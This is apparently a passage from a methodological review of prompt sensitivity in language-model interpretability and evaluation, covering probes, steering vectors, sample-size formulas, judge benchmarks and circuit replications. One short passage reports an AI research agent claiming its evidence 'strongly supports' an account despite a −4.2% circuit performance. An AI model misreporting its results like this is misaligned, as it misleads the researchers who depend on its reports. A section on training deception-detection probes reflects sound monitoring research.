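The claim by Chaudhary and colleagues that scores rise with model size held up. Larger models have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances of a high score by luck. Noël subtracted an estimate of this advantage, and the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Even if the 15 models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.83, so the relationship is probably positive but could be weak. Noël couldn't run the stronger control with random signs on these models, some of which are very large.

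Chaudhary and colleagues had excluded Qwen models from their main analysis because of odd results, particularly unusually high scores from small models. They linked these results to contamination, the possible presence of test data in the models' training data. In Noël's experiment, the small models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers. Contamination is a property of the model and should show up under any wrapper, so small models outscoring large ones can't establish it alone.

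Manek's main claim concerns the layer where the probe works best, which in Qwen 2.5 was 97% of the way through the model at 3 billion parameters and only 2% of the way through at 14 billion. But many layers score almost equally well, so a small change in the items can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the items, it typically moved across 26% of the layers, and in the worst case across 83%. The shift Manek reports is larger than the typical movement and may be real, but Noël concludes that a single best layer is too imprecise to establish it.

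Noël also attributes the two studies' disagreement about size to the choice of wrapper, because both published correlations fall inside the range from the 36 wrappers. This argument is weak because the range covers 96% of possible correlations, so almost any result would fall inside it. The two studies also appear to have used the same set of 203 contrasts. If so, wording can't explain their disagreement. They tested different generations of models from mostly different families, which could explain the disagreement without any wrapper effect.

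The reanalysis was possible only because both groups had released their data. However, two of the released score files seem to have layers and items swapped, and whether a published relationship with size is positive or negative depends on which arrangement the researchers intended.

### Other model families

The 0.8% figure comes from just four models in one family. Noël repeated the main analysis on two more families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2:

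| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to model | Wrapper–model interaction relative to item–model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 2.1 times |

The choice of wrapper can reverse the trend in all three families, but the size of the problem varies greatly. In OLMo-2, five of the six wrappers give a rising score, so one wrapper picked at random would usually give the same answer as trying them all. The percentages are imprecise because each family has so few models.

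Noël also wrote the wrappers to differ, and nobody has sampled the framings that researchers use. Some wrappers describe different situations, such as a public benchmark, a safety certification and an attempt to provoke bad behaviour, and a model might reasonably represent these differently. Under Messing's condition, wordings form one population only if they measure the same thing, so part of the "wrapper effect" may be a real difference between kinds of evaluation.

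### Probes for deception and truth

The performance of deception probes also depends on the instructions used to train them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether an instruction had asked for honesty or deception. The model's response was the same factual statement in both cases. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception elsewhere, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

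The default instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. On one test of lying under pressure, the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. An instruction pair that specifically described dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair by comparing results on the same test, so some of the gain is probably luck. Many of their pairs target different types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, so the 70.6% includes differences in meaning as well as wording.

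Adding a simple instruction to a prompt can change the direction that a truthfulness probe learns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on the same task with and without an instruction to judge correctness. For some factual recall tasks, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Probes for arithmetic transferred better between the two formats.

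### From reading to steering

A probe has to separate prompts and a steering vector has to change behaviour, and these two tests can favour different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, studied a range of directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two mean activations, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives less weight to dimensions in which each group varies a lot, which helps a probe. When λ is very large, the direction becomes the plain difference of means. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of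 layer, model and concept. So a wording effect on probe scores may not carry over to steering.

Steering vectors can be unreliable even within a single prompt format. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested them on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They added a vector to the activations of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at several strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and measured how fast the logit difference between the desired and undesired answers rose with the strength. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the desired behaviour for almost half of the questions, which the average over all questions had hidden.

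Part of the cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues made "A" and "B" the desired answer equally often, but the vectors still worked better for one letter, and which letter depended on the dataset. When they added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts, the effects were weaker on average, but datasets that had been easy to steer mostly remained so. The correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

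### Seven ways to build a steering vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the prompts used to build steering vectors for Llama 2 7B on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. They compared seven prompt types. Six added an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, each with or without the answer filled in. The seventh added only the filled-in answer. They built every vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, always in the same format.

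Steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on which two prompt types they came from. The vectors from all seven prompt types still moved the model towards the desired behaviour on average, and no type was clearly best. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

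*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer analysis of the same experiments, shows that the effects of different prompt types agree much more across datasets than on individual questions. Datasets that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy with the others, and for many pairs of types the correlation across datasets exceeded 0.8. But vectors built from five examples without a filled-in answer tended to help on the questions where vectors from some other types did harm.

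Some of the difference in direction comes from where the activation was recorded. Braun recorded it at the answer when the prompt had the answer filled in, and just before the answer otherwise. The model is doing different things at those two points. But even among the three prompt types without a filled-in answer, the cosines between directions were only 0.32 to 0.44.

Prompts with instructions also gave very stable vectors. When these prompts had no filled-in answer, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs on most datasets. As in Noël's experiment, a shared framing made the direction reproducible, but these vectors steered no better than the rest.

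Steering was more likely to succeed when the activation differences for individual questions pointed the same way, as measured with the model seeing only the question and its filled-in answer. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts can't make steering reliable for a behaviour that has no single direction. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation within one 2023 model. Testing every vector in the same format may also have favoured those built in that format.

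### Different directions, same average effect

Vectors that point in different directions can have the same average effect. For a small push *v*, the logit difference on question *i* changes by approximately *gᵢ* · *v*, where *gᵢ* is the gradient, the direction in which that question's answer is most sensitive. The average effect therefore depends only on how far *v* extends along the average gradient, and the part of *v* perpendicular to it can point anywhere.

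In a made-up three-dimensional example, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of only 0.2. The gradient for each question is (1, *p*, *q*), where *p* and *q* vary independently across questions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first vector has an effect of 1 + 2*p* and the second an effect of 1 + 2*q*, so both average 1. If *p* and *q* are normally distributed, each vector also moves 31% of questions the wrong way, and the two sets of reversals are unrelated. This is close to what Braun observed, though real models are not exactly linear.

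A successful steering experiment can't identify the direction that represents a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically different vectors produce equivalent behaviour, and that testing them on more varied prompts did not distinguish them. A steering vector can still increase a behaviour on average when the wording changes, but showing that it is the model's representation of that behaviour requires other evidence. Even if both claims are true, the vector may fail on a particular new prompt.

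The size of the differences also helps explain why wording changed Noël's ranking of models but not Braun's ranking of datasets. On Braun's six easiest datasets, the average shift in the logit difference was between 2.12 and 3.15, while on the six hardest it was negative for some prompt types. Changing the prompt type rarely closed a gap that large. Noël's four Qwen2.5 models differed by only 0.023 after averaging over wrappers, so almost any change of wrapper could reorder them.

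## How many prompts a claim needs

The number of prompts a study needs depends on what it claims and on how much results vary between templates and between fillings of the same template. A claim about almost every wording needs dozens of templates. Adding fillings to the same templates helps only while differences between fillings make up a large part of the error.

| Claim | What to count | Number needed |
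|---|---|---|
| Existence | Prompts | One genuine case, plus a control |
| Restricted: the average effect in one template, to within 0.05 | Fillings | 64 |
| Average: the average effect across templates, to within 0.05 | Templates | 24, with ten fillings each |
| Near-universal: the effect fails in under 5% of templates | Templates | 59, with no failures |

The two middle rows use the earlier patching example, where one attention head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between templates and 0.20 between fillings of the same template.

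### Templates and fillings for an average

Ten templates with 100 prompts each put the average effect at 0.15, with a 95% margin of 0.073 on either side. To bring the margin down to 0.05, the researcher looks for the smallest number of templates *T* for which

$$t_{T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item}}/m}{T}} \le 0.05$$

Here *m* is the number of fillings per template, and *t* is the multiplier from the t distribution, about 2.1 for 20 templates. Several combinations reach the target. The last column gives the effort each requires, measured in prompts, assuming that writing and checking one template takes as much effort as running 25 prompts.

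| Fillings per template | Templates | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 2,080 |
| 10 | 24 | 240 | 840 |
| 20 | 21 | 420 | 945 |
| 100 | 19 | 1,900 | 2,375 |
| Unlimited | 18 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Going from 10 to 100 fillings saves five templates and adds 1,660 prompts. The cheapest number of fillings is approximately

$$m = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}}{\sigma_{\text{template}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a template}}{\text{cost of a prompt}}}$$

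which is 2 × √25 = 10 in this case. If a prompt costs as much as a template, the best number is two. That can happen when a researcher scores every edge exactly, since one prompt then takes about 30,000 runs even in GPT-2 small.

These figures assume that the researcher knows the true standard deviations. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the spread between templates, so the interval will be wider than planned more than 40% of the time. Someone who has to reach the target should add a few templates.

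### The limit on power

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. In the simplest experiments, it approaches 100% as the number of participants grows. Most power formulas don't cover experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*). In those experiments, power generally levels off below 100% if only one of the two samples grows (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*).

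One of their examples is a design in which every participant responds to two different sets of stimuli, such as photographs of two groups of people. The true difference between the sets is half a standard deviation. Adding participants removes the error due to participants, but leaves a standard error of 2√(*V*/*q*), where *V* is the share of variance due to the photographs and *q* is the total number of photographs. With eight photographs and a share of 30%, this is 0.39, so the difference of 0.5 is only 1.3 standard errors, and even unlimited participants would usually fail to detect it. The limits on power for a test at the 5% level are approximately:

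| Photographs | 10% of variance due to photographs | 30% of variance due to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% | 20% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

Judd and colleagues suspect that many researchers overlook this limit. They cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

For a language model, fillings and repeated outputs take the place of participants. If the number of fillings per template grows without limit, the item and output terms vanish from the variance, and the standard error falls to

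$$SE_{\min} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{template}}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Repeating outputs without adding fillings removes even less of the error. With ten templates and a standard deviation of 0.10 between them, the standard error can't fall below 0.032. If the head's true average effect is 0.05, the study has at most a 29% chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power takes 34 templates, even with unlimited fillings.

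Adding templates has no such limit. Each filling belongs to one template, so new templates also add fillings, and power can approach 100%. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) gives similar advice for experiments on people, finding that extra participants raise power more than extra trials per participant. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of perception, traditionally test a few people on many trials each, much as a circuit study may run thousands of fillings of a few templates. That is reasonable if the effect barely varies between people or, as with the attention heads Trott studied, between prompts.

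Reusing fillings can also waste prompts. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 30 participants each give 15 responses. The study samples 15 stimuli if everyone sees the same ones, but 450 if everyone sees different ones. A researcher can likewise choose new names for every template. Suppose, as an extreme case, that differences between fillings come entirely from the names and are the same in every template. Reusing ten names across 24 templates would then give a standard error of 0.066, compared with 0.024 for 240 different names.

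More uniform stimuli also raise power but, like matched word lists, they narrow the claim. Judd and colleagues mention that researchers often edit facial hair out of photographs, which means they can't generalize their results to unedited faces.

### When no template fails

A near-universal claim needs a limit on the failure rate. If a circuit fails on a share *p* of all templates, the chance that *T* random templates all pass is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

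$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/T}$$

| Templates tested, all passing | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A circuit that works on all ten templates tested could therefore still fail on a quarter of wordings. Success on all 15 templates of the original IOI dataset would show at most that the failure rate is below 18%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 templates with no failures, 93 with one failure, and 124 with two.

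Prompts have to be counted by template, because fillings of the same template tend to pass or fail together. If ten templates with 100 fillings each give 1,000 passes, treating the passes as independent would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but that limit applies only to new fillings of the same ten templates. Each template still needs enough fillings to show whether it passes, especially if its faithfulness is close to the threshold.

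A researcher who assumes that effects follow a bell curve needs fewer templates. With ten, the mean must be at least 2.9 standard deviations above the pass mark to support the claim that at least 95% of templates pass. In the patching example, the mean is only 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the claim that the head almost always has a positive effect fails this test too. The assumption is hardest to defend for near-universal claims, because a rare second mechanism would cause failures that a bell curve fitted to the other templates would not predict. If 10% of templates use a different mechanism, a sample of ten will miss all of them 35% of the time.

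The difficulty is in drawing templates at random. If researchers write 59 similar templates, the guarantee covers only templates like those. The endless variety of templates that worried Wu and colleagues is not itself an obstacle, because the formula doesn't include the number of possible templates. A random sample of 59 gives the same guarantee whether there are a thousand or infinitely many.

### Wrappers for a comparison between models

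A study that ranks models needs a high generalizability coefficient, meaning that most of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between the models. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.80. For probes scored with *k* wrappers and *n* blocks of items, Noël uses

$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mw}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{res}/(kn)}$$

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models. The next two terms describe how much the models' ranking depends on the wrapper and on the items, and the last is the remaining error. The formula omits wrapper effects that raise or lower every model's score equally, because they leave the ranking unchanged. Those effects do matter for a claim about a model's absolute score, so the corresponding coefficient is lower.

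For the four Qwen2.5 models, the coefficient is 0.018 with one wrapper. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because more items do not reduce σ²ₘ𝓌. With the existing 400 items, it would rise to 0.541 if the number of wrappers were unlimited. The remaining error would come from the item term, so reaching 0.80 would require more than three times as many items. Even with unlimited items, reaching 0.80 would take roughly 190 wrappers.

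Noël's recommendations are much lower because they rest on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Needed for a coefficient of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 models differ as much as Noël measured | Out of reach with 400 items |
| Qwen2.5 models differ as much as published scores imply | About 9 wrappers |
| OLMo-2 models differ as much as Noël measured | 10 wrappers |
| Evaluation and deployment framings are separate samples | 56 evaluation framings |

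The figure of nine is optimistic. The published scores of the Qwen2.5 models are spread more than four times as widely as their averages over the 36 wrappers, so their variance is about 20 times as large. But the published spread comes from a single wrapper, so it includes the error that extra wrappers would average out. The figure of ten doesn't have this problem, since OLMo-2 models really do differ more under Noël's wrappers, but it is imprecise because it rests on only four models.

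The figure of 56 comes from counting the sample differently. Each of Noël's six evaluation framings appears in six of the 36 wrappers. Treating the wrappers as 36 independent draws gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, but allowing for the repeated framings lowers it to 0.257. Adding more deployment framings can't reduce the error from using only six evaluation framings. The evaluation framings also seem to affect the ranking more than the deployment framings do, though the estimated ratio of 7.4 has an interval from about 1 to 53.

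Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Noël's main experiments, on ten small models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Writing 56 evaluation framings that all measure the same thing would be harder.

The coefficient also depends heavily on which models are in the comparison, because it is a ratio. When Noël compared model families using one wrapper, adding a fourth family raised the coefficient from 0.00002 to 0.640. With that family included, five wrappers appeared to be enough. All the models in the new family have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the analysis could not separate the effect of family from that of size. Noël does not treat 0.640 as a measure of reliability. Researchers can make almost any test look reliable by including one very weak model.

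### The smallest detectable difference

For a comparison of two particular models, it is more useful to know how large a difference the study could detect. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates this for benchmarks in which one language model, the judge, scores the answers of others. If σ²_δ stands for the error terms in the denominator of the coefficient, with judges in place of wrappers, the smallest difference that exceeds the noise at the 95% level is

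$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

This formula leaves out the variance between models, which is usually the least certain quantity. In Anand's data, the interval for the smallest detectable difference was about ±7%, while the interval for the variance between models was wider than the estimate itself.

Anand collected 350,000 judgments of up to 42 combinations of model and prompt configuration, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across four question sets. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers on comparable scales was 0.28 points.

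Questions could not make up for having only one judge. The table gives Anand's results for MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, with its own scoring instructions:

| Target coefficient | Questions needed with one judge | Judges needed with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77 | 2 |
| 0.78 | 209 | 3 |
| 0.80 | No number is enough | 3 |

The limit for one judge is 0.798, and the number of questions needed grows rapidly as the target approaches it. The number of fillings needed grows in the same way when the number of templates is fixed.

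Anand's limits treat the judge as a random effect. If a paper claims only that one system scores higher with a named judge, the judge's preferences are part of the claim, not an error. The difference could then be reliable even if it is below Anand's threshold, but it would be weak evidence of what other judges would prefer.

Improving measurement can help more than enlarging the sample. On the same prompts, replacing a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986. But a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so researchers who use this method have to run both orders.

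### Spending a fixed budget

Messing starts from the budget instead of a target. The researcher runs a small pilot, estimates the variance components, and uses them in a variance formula to predict the error of any proposed design. The researcher then allocates the next model calls where they would reduce the predicted error most.

On MMLU, the method prioritized adding questions over adding wordings. Even so, researchers who used only one wording would be unable to reduce their error further once they ran out of questions. With a large budget, using only one wording about doubled the error.

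On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered most. Messing compared 360 designs with a baseline of 141 items, one wording, one judge and one run. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs required 120 times as many judgments as the baseline and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

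Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, calculate how many prompt variations a benchmark needs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set a tolerance. They suggest that the average score should be within one percentage point of its true value with a probability of at least 90%, and apply the same rule to the variance.
2. Define which changes preserve the meaning, such as rewording the instruction or reordering the answer options.
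3. Run a reference model on 100 random variations, and find the smallest number of variations whose results usually stay within the tolerance of the results for all 100.
4. Test every model on that many variations.

The number of variations needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheaper model may give a safe estimate for a more expensive one, though this evidence comes from a single pair of related models. The runs cost $420 for the 70-billion-parameter reference model and between $60 and $100 for each of the other four main models.

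The third step underestimates the number of variations needed when scores vary a lot. It treats the 100 variations as the whole population, so the error falls to zero at 100 by construction. If scores have a standard deviation of five percentage points across variations, the procedure would recommend about 50, but reaching the same tolerance for an unlimited population takes about 96. Lior and colleagues define their population as all meaning-preserving variations, so the larger number applies.

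Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost of each template instead. Their method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the possible combinations of template and question, spread evenly over both. In its simplest form, it predicts the rest with

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where θ describes how much template *i* helps the model and β describes how hard question *j* is. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates for the price of running the benchmark about twice. Estimates of the median were good even with small budgets, while the best and worst templates needed more data.

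PromptEval makes it practical to use many templates, but it treats them as a fixed effect. Its estimates describe the 100 templates it is given, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them. The simple formula also assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale. That may be a reasonable approximation for benchmark accuracy, but it is a poor one for patching effects if the model uses different mechanisms on different templates.

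### Pilot studies

A pilot is most useful for showing which variance component dominates. In Messing's simulations, a pilot always identified the single most useful change to the design. It estimates the number of templates needed much less precisely. In the patching example, ten pilot templates give an interval of 0.07 to 0.18 for the standard deviation. The point estimate suggests that a margin of 0.05 takes 19 templates with 100 fillings each, but the number needed could be anywhere from 11 to 55.

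One solution is to plan with a higher standard deviation. In this example, there is an 80% chance that the true value is below about 0.13, and planning with that figure gives about 30 templates. If templates take little effort to write, the researcher can also reuse the pilot templates in the main study and update the estimate as new ones are added. Templates that guided the search for a circuit are an exception, since the circuit may fit them unusually well.

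One faulty prompt can distort a pilot. Messing left out a fifth MMLU wording because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The researcher would then have spent the budget on more wordings when the problem was the answer format.

Pilots can also miss real variation. When Anand first ran each judgment several times, the service that passed on the requests returned a saved copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time, so the judges looked perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because every response had an identification number.

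### Paraphrases written by a language model

Writing 59 templates by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model for paraphrases. These paraphrases come from one model, often from one original sentence, and tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 variations of a judge's instructions, then kept 100 after deleting those that were too similar.

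The design effect measures how much such resemblance reduces the effective sample size. If 100 paraphrases come from five original sentences, 20 from each, and the intraclass correlation between paraphrases of the same sentence is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 100 paraphrases provide about as much information as 15 independent templates. The researcher can account for this by treating each original sentence as a cluster, but five clusters are very few.

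Using several models to generate paraphrases may help less than their number suggests if the models are closely related. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel of judges from one company provides less independent evidence than its size implies. Anand's experiment did not test whether paraphrases have the same problem.

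Deleting near-duplicates makes the remaining prompts more varied, but it can't add kinds of wording that the generator never produces. It also changes the population the prompts represent, since unusual phrasings are more likely to be kept than common ones. A researcher who wants to know how a circuit performs on typical wordings should keep the duplicates or weight each remaining prompt by how many of the original prompts it represents.

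Machine-written prompts have an advantage over hand-written ones because their population can be defined exactly, as everything a given model would write in response to a given instruction. Random outputs from the model under that instruction are a true random sample of this population. To test whether the claim also holds for what people write, the researcher can collect a few dozen sentences from real text and compare the results. If the circuit does clearly worse on the real sentences, more paraphrases from the same generator won't correct the estimate.

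## How often findings fail on new prompts

Nobody knows how often findings about language models fail on new prompts. Studies report failure rates from zero to more than 90%, but they test different kinds of findings and define failure differently.

### What counts as a failure

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) distinguish reproducibility (getting the same result from the original data) from replication (which requires new data). A replication on new prompts can fail because the effect reverses, loses statistical significance, shrinks, or falls short of the original by more than sampling noise would explain.

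These definitions give very different rates even for a sound finding. Suppose that one study finds a significant effect, and that a second study of the same size tests it on new prompts. Each has 80% power to detect the effect at its original true size. The table gives the chance that the second study "fails":

| Definition of failure | True effect unchanged | True effect half as large |
|---|---|---|
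| The estimate has the opposite sign | 0.3% | 8% |
| The estimate is not significant at the 5% level | 20% | 71% |
| The estimate is smaller than the original one | 60% | 92% |
| The shortfall is significant at the 5% level | 3% | 21% |

If failure means a non-significant result, a replication with 80% power fails one time in five even when the effect is unchanged. The replication's estimate is also smaller than the original 60% of the time, because original studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance. Testing whether the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than the original rarely flags an unchanged effect, but with studies of this size it misses about four in five cases where the true effect has halved.

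In real data, the failure rate depends just as much on how failure is defined. Rai and colleagues compared circuits across 136 pairs of task variants. Transfer failed in both directions for 5% of the pairs and in at least one direction for 68%. In the GSM-Symbolic retest, 19 of 20 models did worse on the altered problems, but only eight significantly so.

### No representative sample

No published project appears to have taken a representative sample of interpretability papers and repeated their experiments on new prompts, and the closest work measures other things.

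*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares what papers claim with the kind of evidence they offer. Of about 185 empirical claims, 53.5% went further than their evidence, for example by drawing a causal conclusion from observations alone. The figure falls to 47.0% without the claims that seemed too strong only because of conventional phrasing. These percentages don't measure how often findings fail on new prompts, since a claim may hold or fail there whether or not it is overstated.

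*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses an automated agent to rerun interpretability research, including reports written by AI research agents. One report on IOI concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account, although the circuit's performance was −4.2%. Many reruns failed, often because of missing software packages or mismatched array shapes, but these crashes don't show whether the findings would fail on new prompts.

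Combining the individual studies would not give a field-wide rate either. Researchers choose which findings to retest, and they are more likely to pick a famous or doubtful finding than a typical one. If one finding in ten is fragile, and researchers are five times as likely to retest a fragile finding as a sound one, 36% of the retested findings will be fragile. Researchers also choose the new prompts, sometimes to break the original explanation. Much of the work uses small, old models such as GPT-2 and BERT, and nobody has shown that failure rates are similar in current models.

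### Neurons with several meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, a 2018 Google language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections of text. One neuron's top sentences had different themes in different collections. Those from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

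Pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They agreed on one in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions in activation space, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, so a clear pattern in one collection is weak evidence that a neuron represents that concept in general.

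An automatic check on individual words gave a similar result. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. The test is strict, because noise in the count of a rare word can put one group out of order. Still, 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, so some neurons track the same words in very different text.

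### Circuits and attention heads

The IOI circuit is supposed to find the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by repeating the other name too, so that discarding repeated names should no longer give the right answer. In one version, they added a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary something. In another, they mentioned Mary three times.

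| Prompts (200 of each type) | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit still chose the right name, but by a wider margin than the model it was supposed to explain. This happened because the ablation cut the paths through which the model detects that Mary's name is repeated, so the circuit could detect only the repetition of John's.

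Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts. All 26 heads and 110 edges of the original circuit reappeared, with 10 extra edges when Mary is mentioned twice and 20 when she is mentioned three times. The new circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78. These results support the claim about which heads matter but contradict the idea that the model simply discards the repeated name. The search for extra edges started from the original circuit, which favours reusing its components, although separate tests of all the model's heads also identified the original ones. Both new prompt types make the same kind of change, so the experiment provides little evidence about other rewordings.

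*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* later extended IOI to several languages in the multilingual model mGPT, which combines signals common to all the languages with signals specific to one.

Other studies test whether changing a few attention heads has the same effect on new prompts. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which it usually completes by copying the false answer. Making two heads attend five times as strongly to the false answer suppressed the copying and raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

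Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They first had to correct the dataset, because GPT-2 small could produce the right answer for only about half of the prompts meant to test it. On the corrected data, the intervention raised factual answers from 5% to 46%. They then replaced "Redefine" with five other openings, such as "Review" and "Validate". The intervention raised factual answers with every opening, from 2–6% to 31–50%. Turning the second sentence into a question had about as much effect as the intervention, with half the answers factual before they changed the heads.

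The results also varied by topic. After the intervention, factual answers outnumbered false ones in only three of the 23 subject categories that contained prompts. Two of the three, vehicles and computers, supplied over half the dataset, and their product names often include the right answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". This is strong evidence against the claim that the two heads control the outcome on every topic. It is weaker evidence that they have no effect on other topics, because an intervention can raise the share of factual answers a lot without bringing it above half.

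A replication may also give a different result because the analysis has changed. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, including two prompt formats and five samples of prompts. Each of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit led to a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

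Using the same prompt format throughout lowered the disagreement only to 72.3%, and using the same sample of prompts lowered it to 73.1%. Using the same performance measure lowered it to 59.4%. New prompts could still change the result often, because the other settings were free to vary and could cause most of the disagreement by themselves. If researchers change the prompts and the analysis together and find a different circuit, they can't attribute the difference to the prompts.

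### Edited facts

Model editing changes a model's weights to alter a single fact, for example so that the model places the Louvre in Rome. A good edit should not change other facts. The usual test, CounterFact, uses prompts about related facts and records how often the model still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the newly inserted one.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made one change to this test by stating the edited fact before each question. They compared two specialised editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, were:

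| Version of GPT-J | Original questions | Edited fact stated first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

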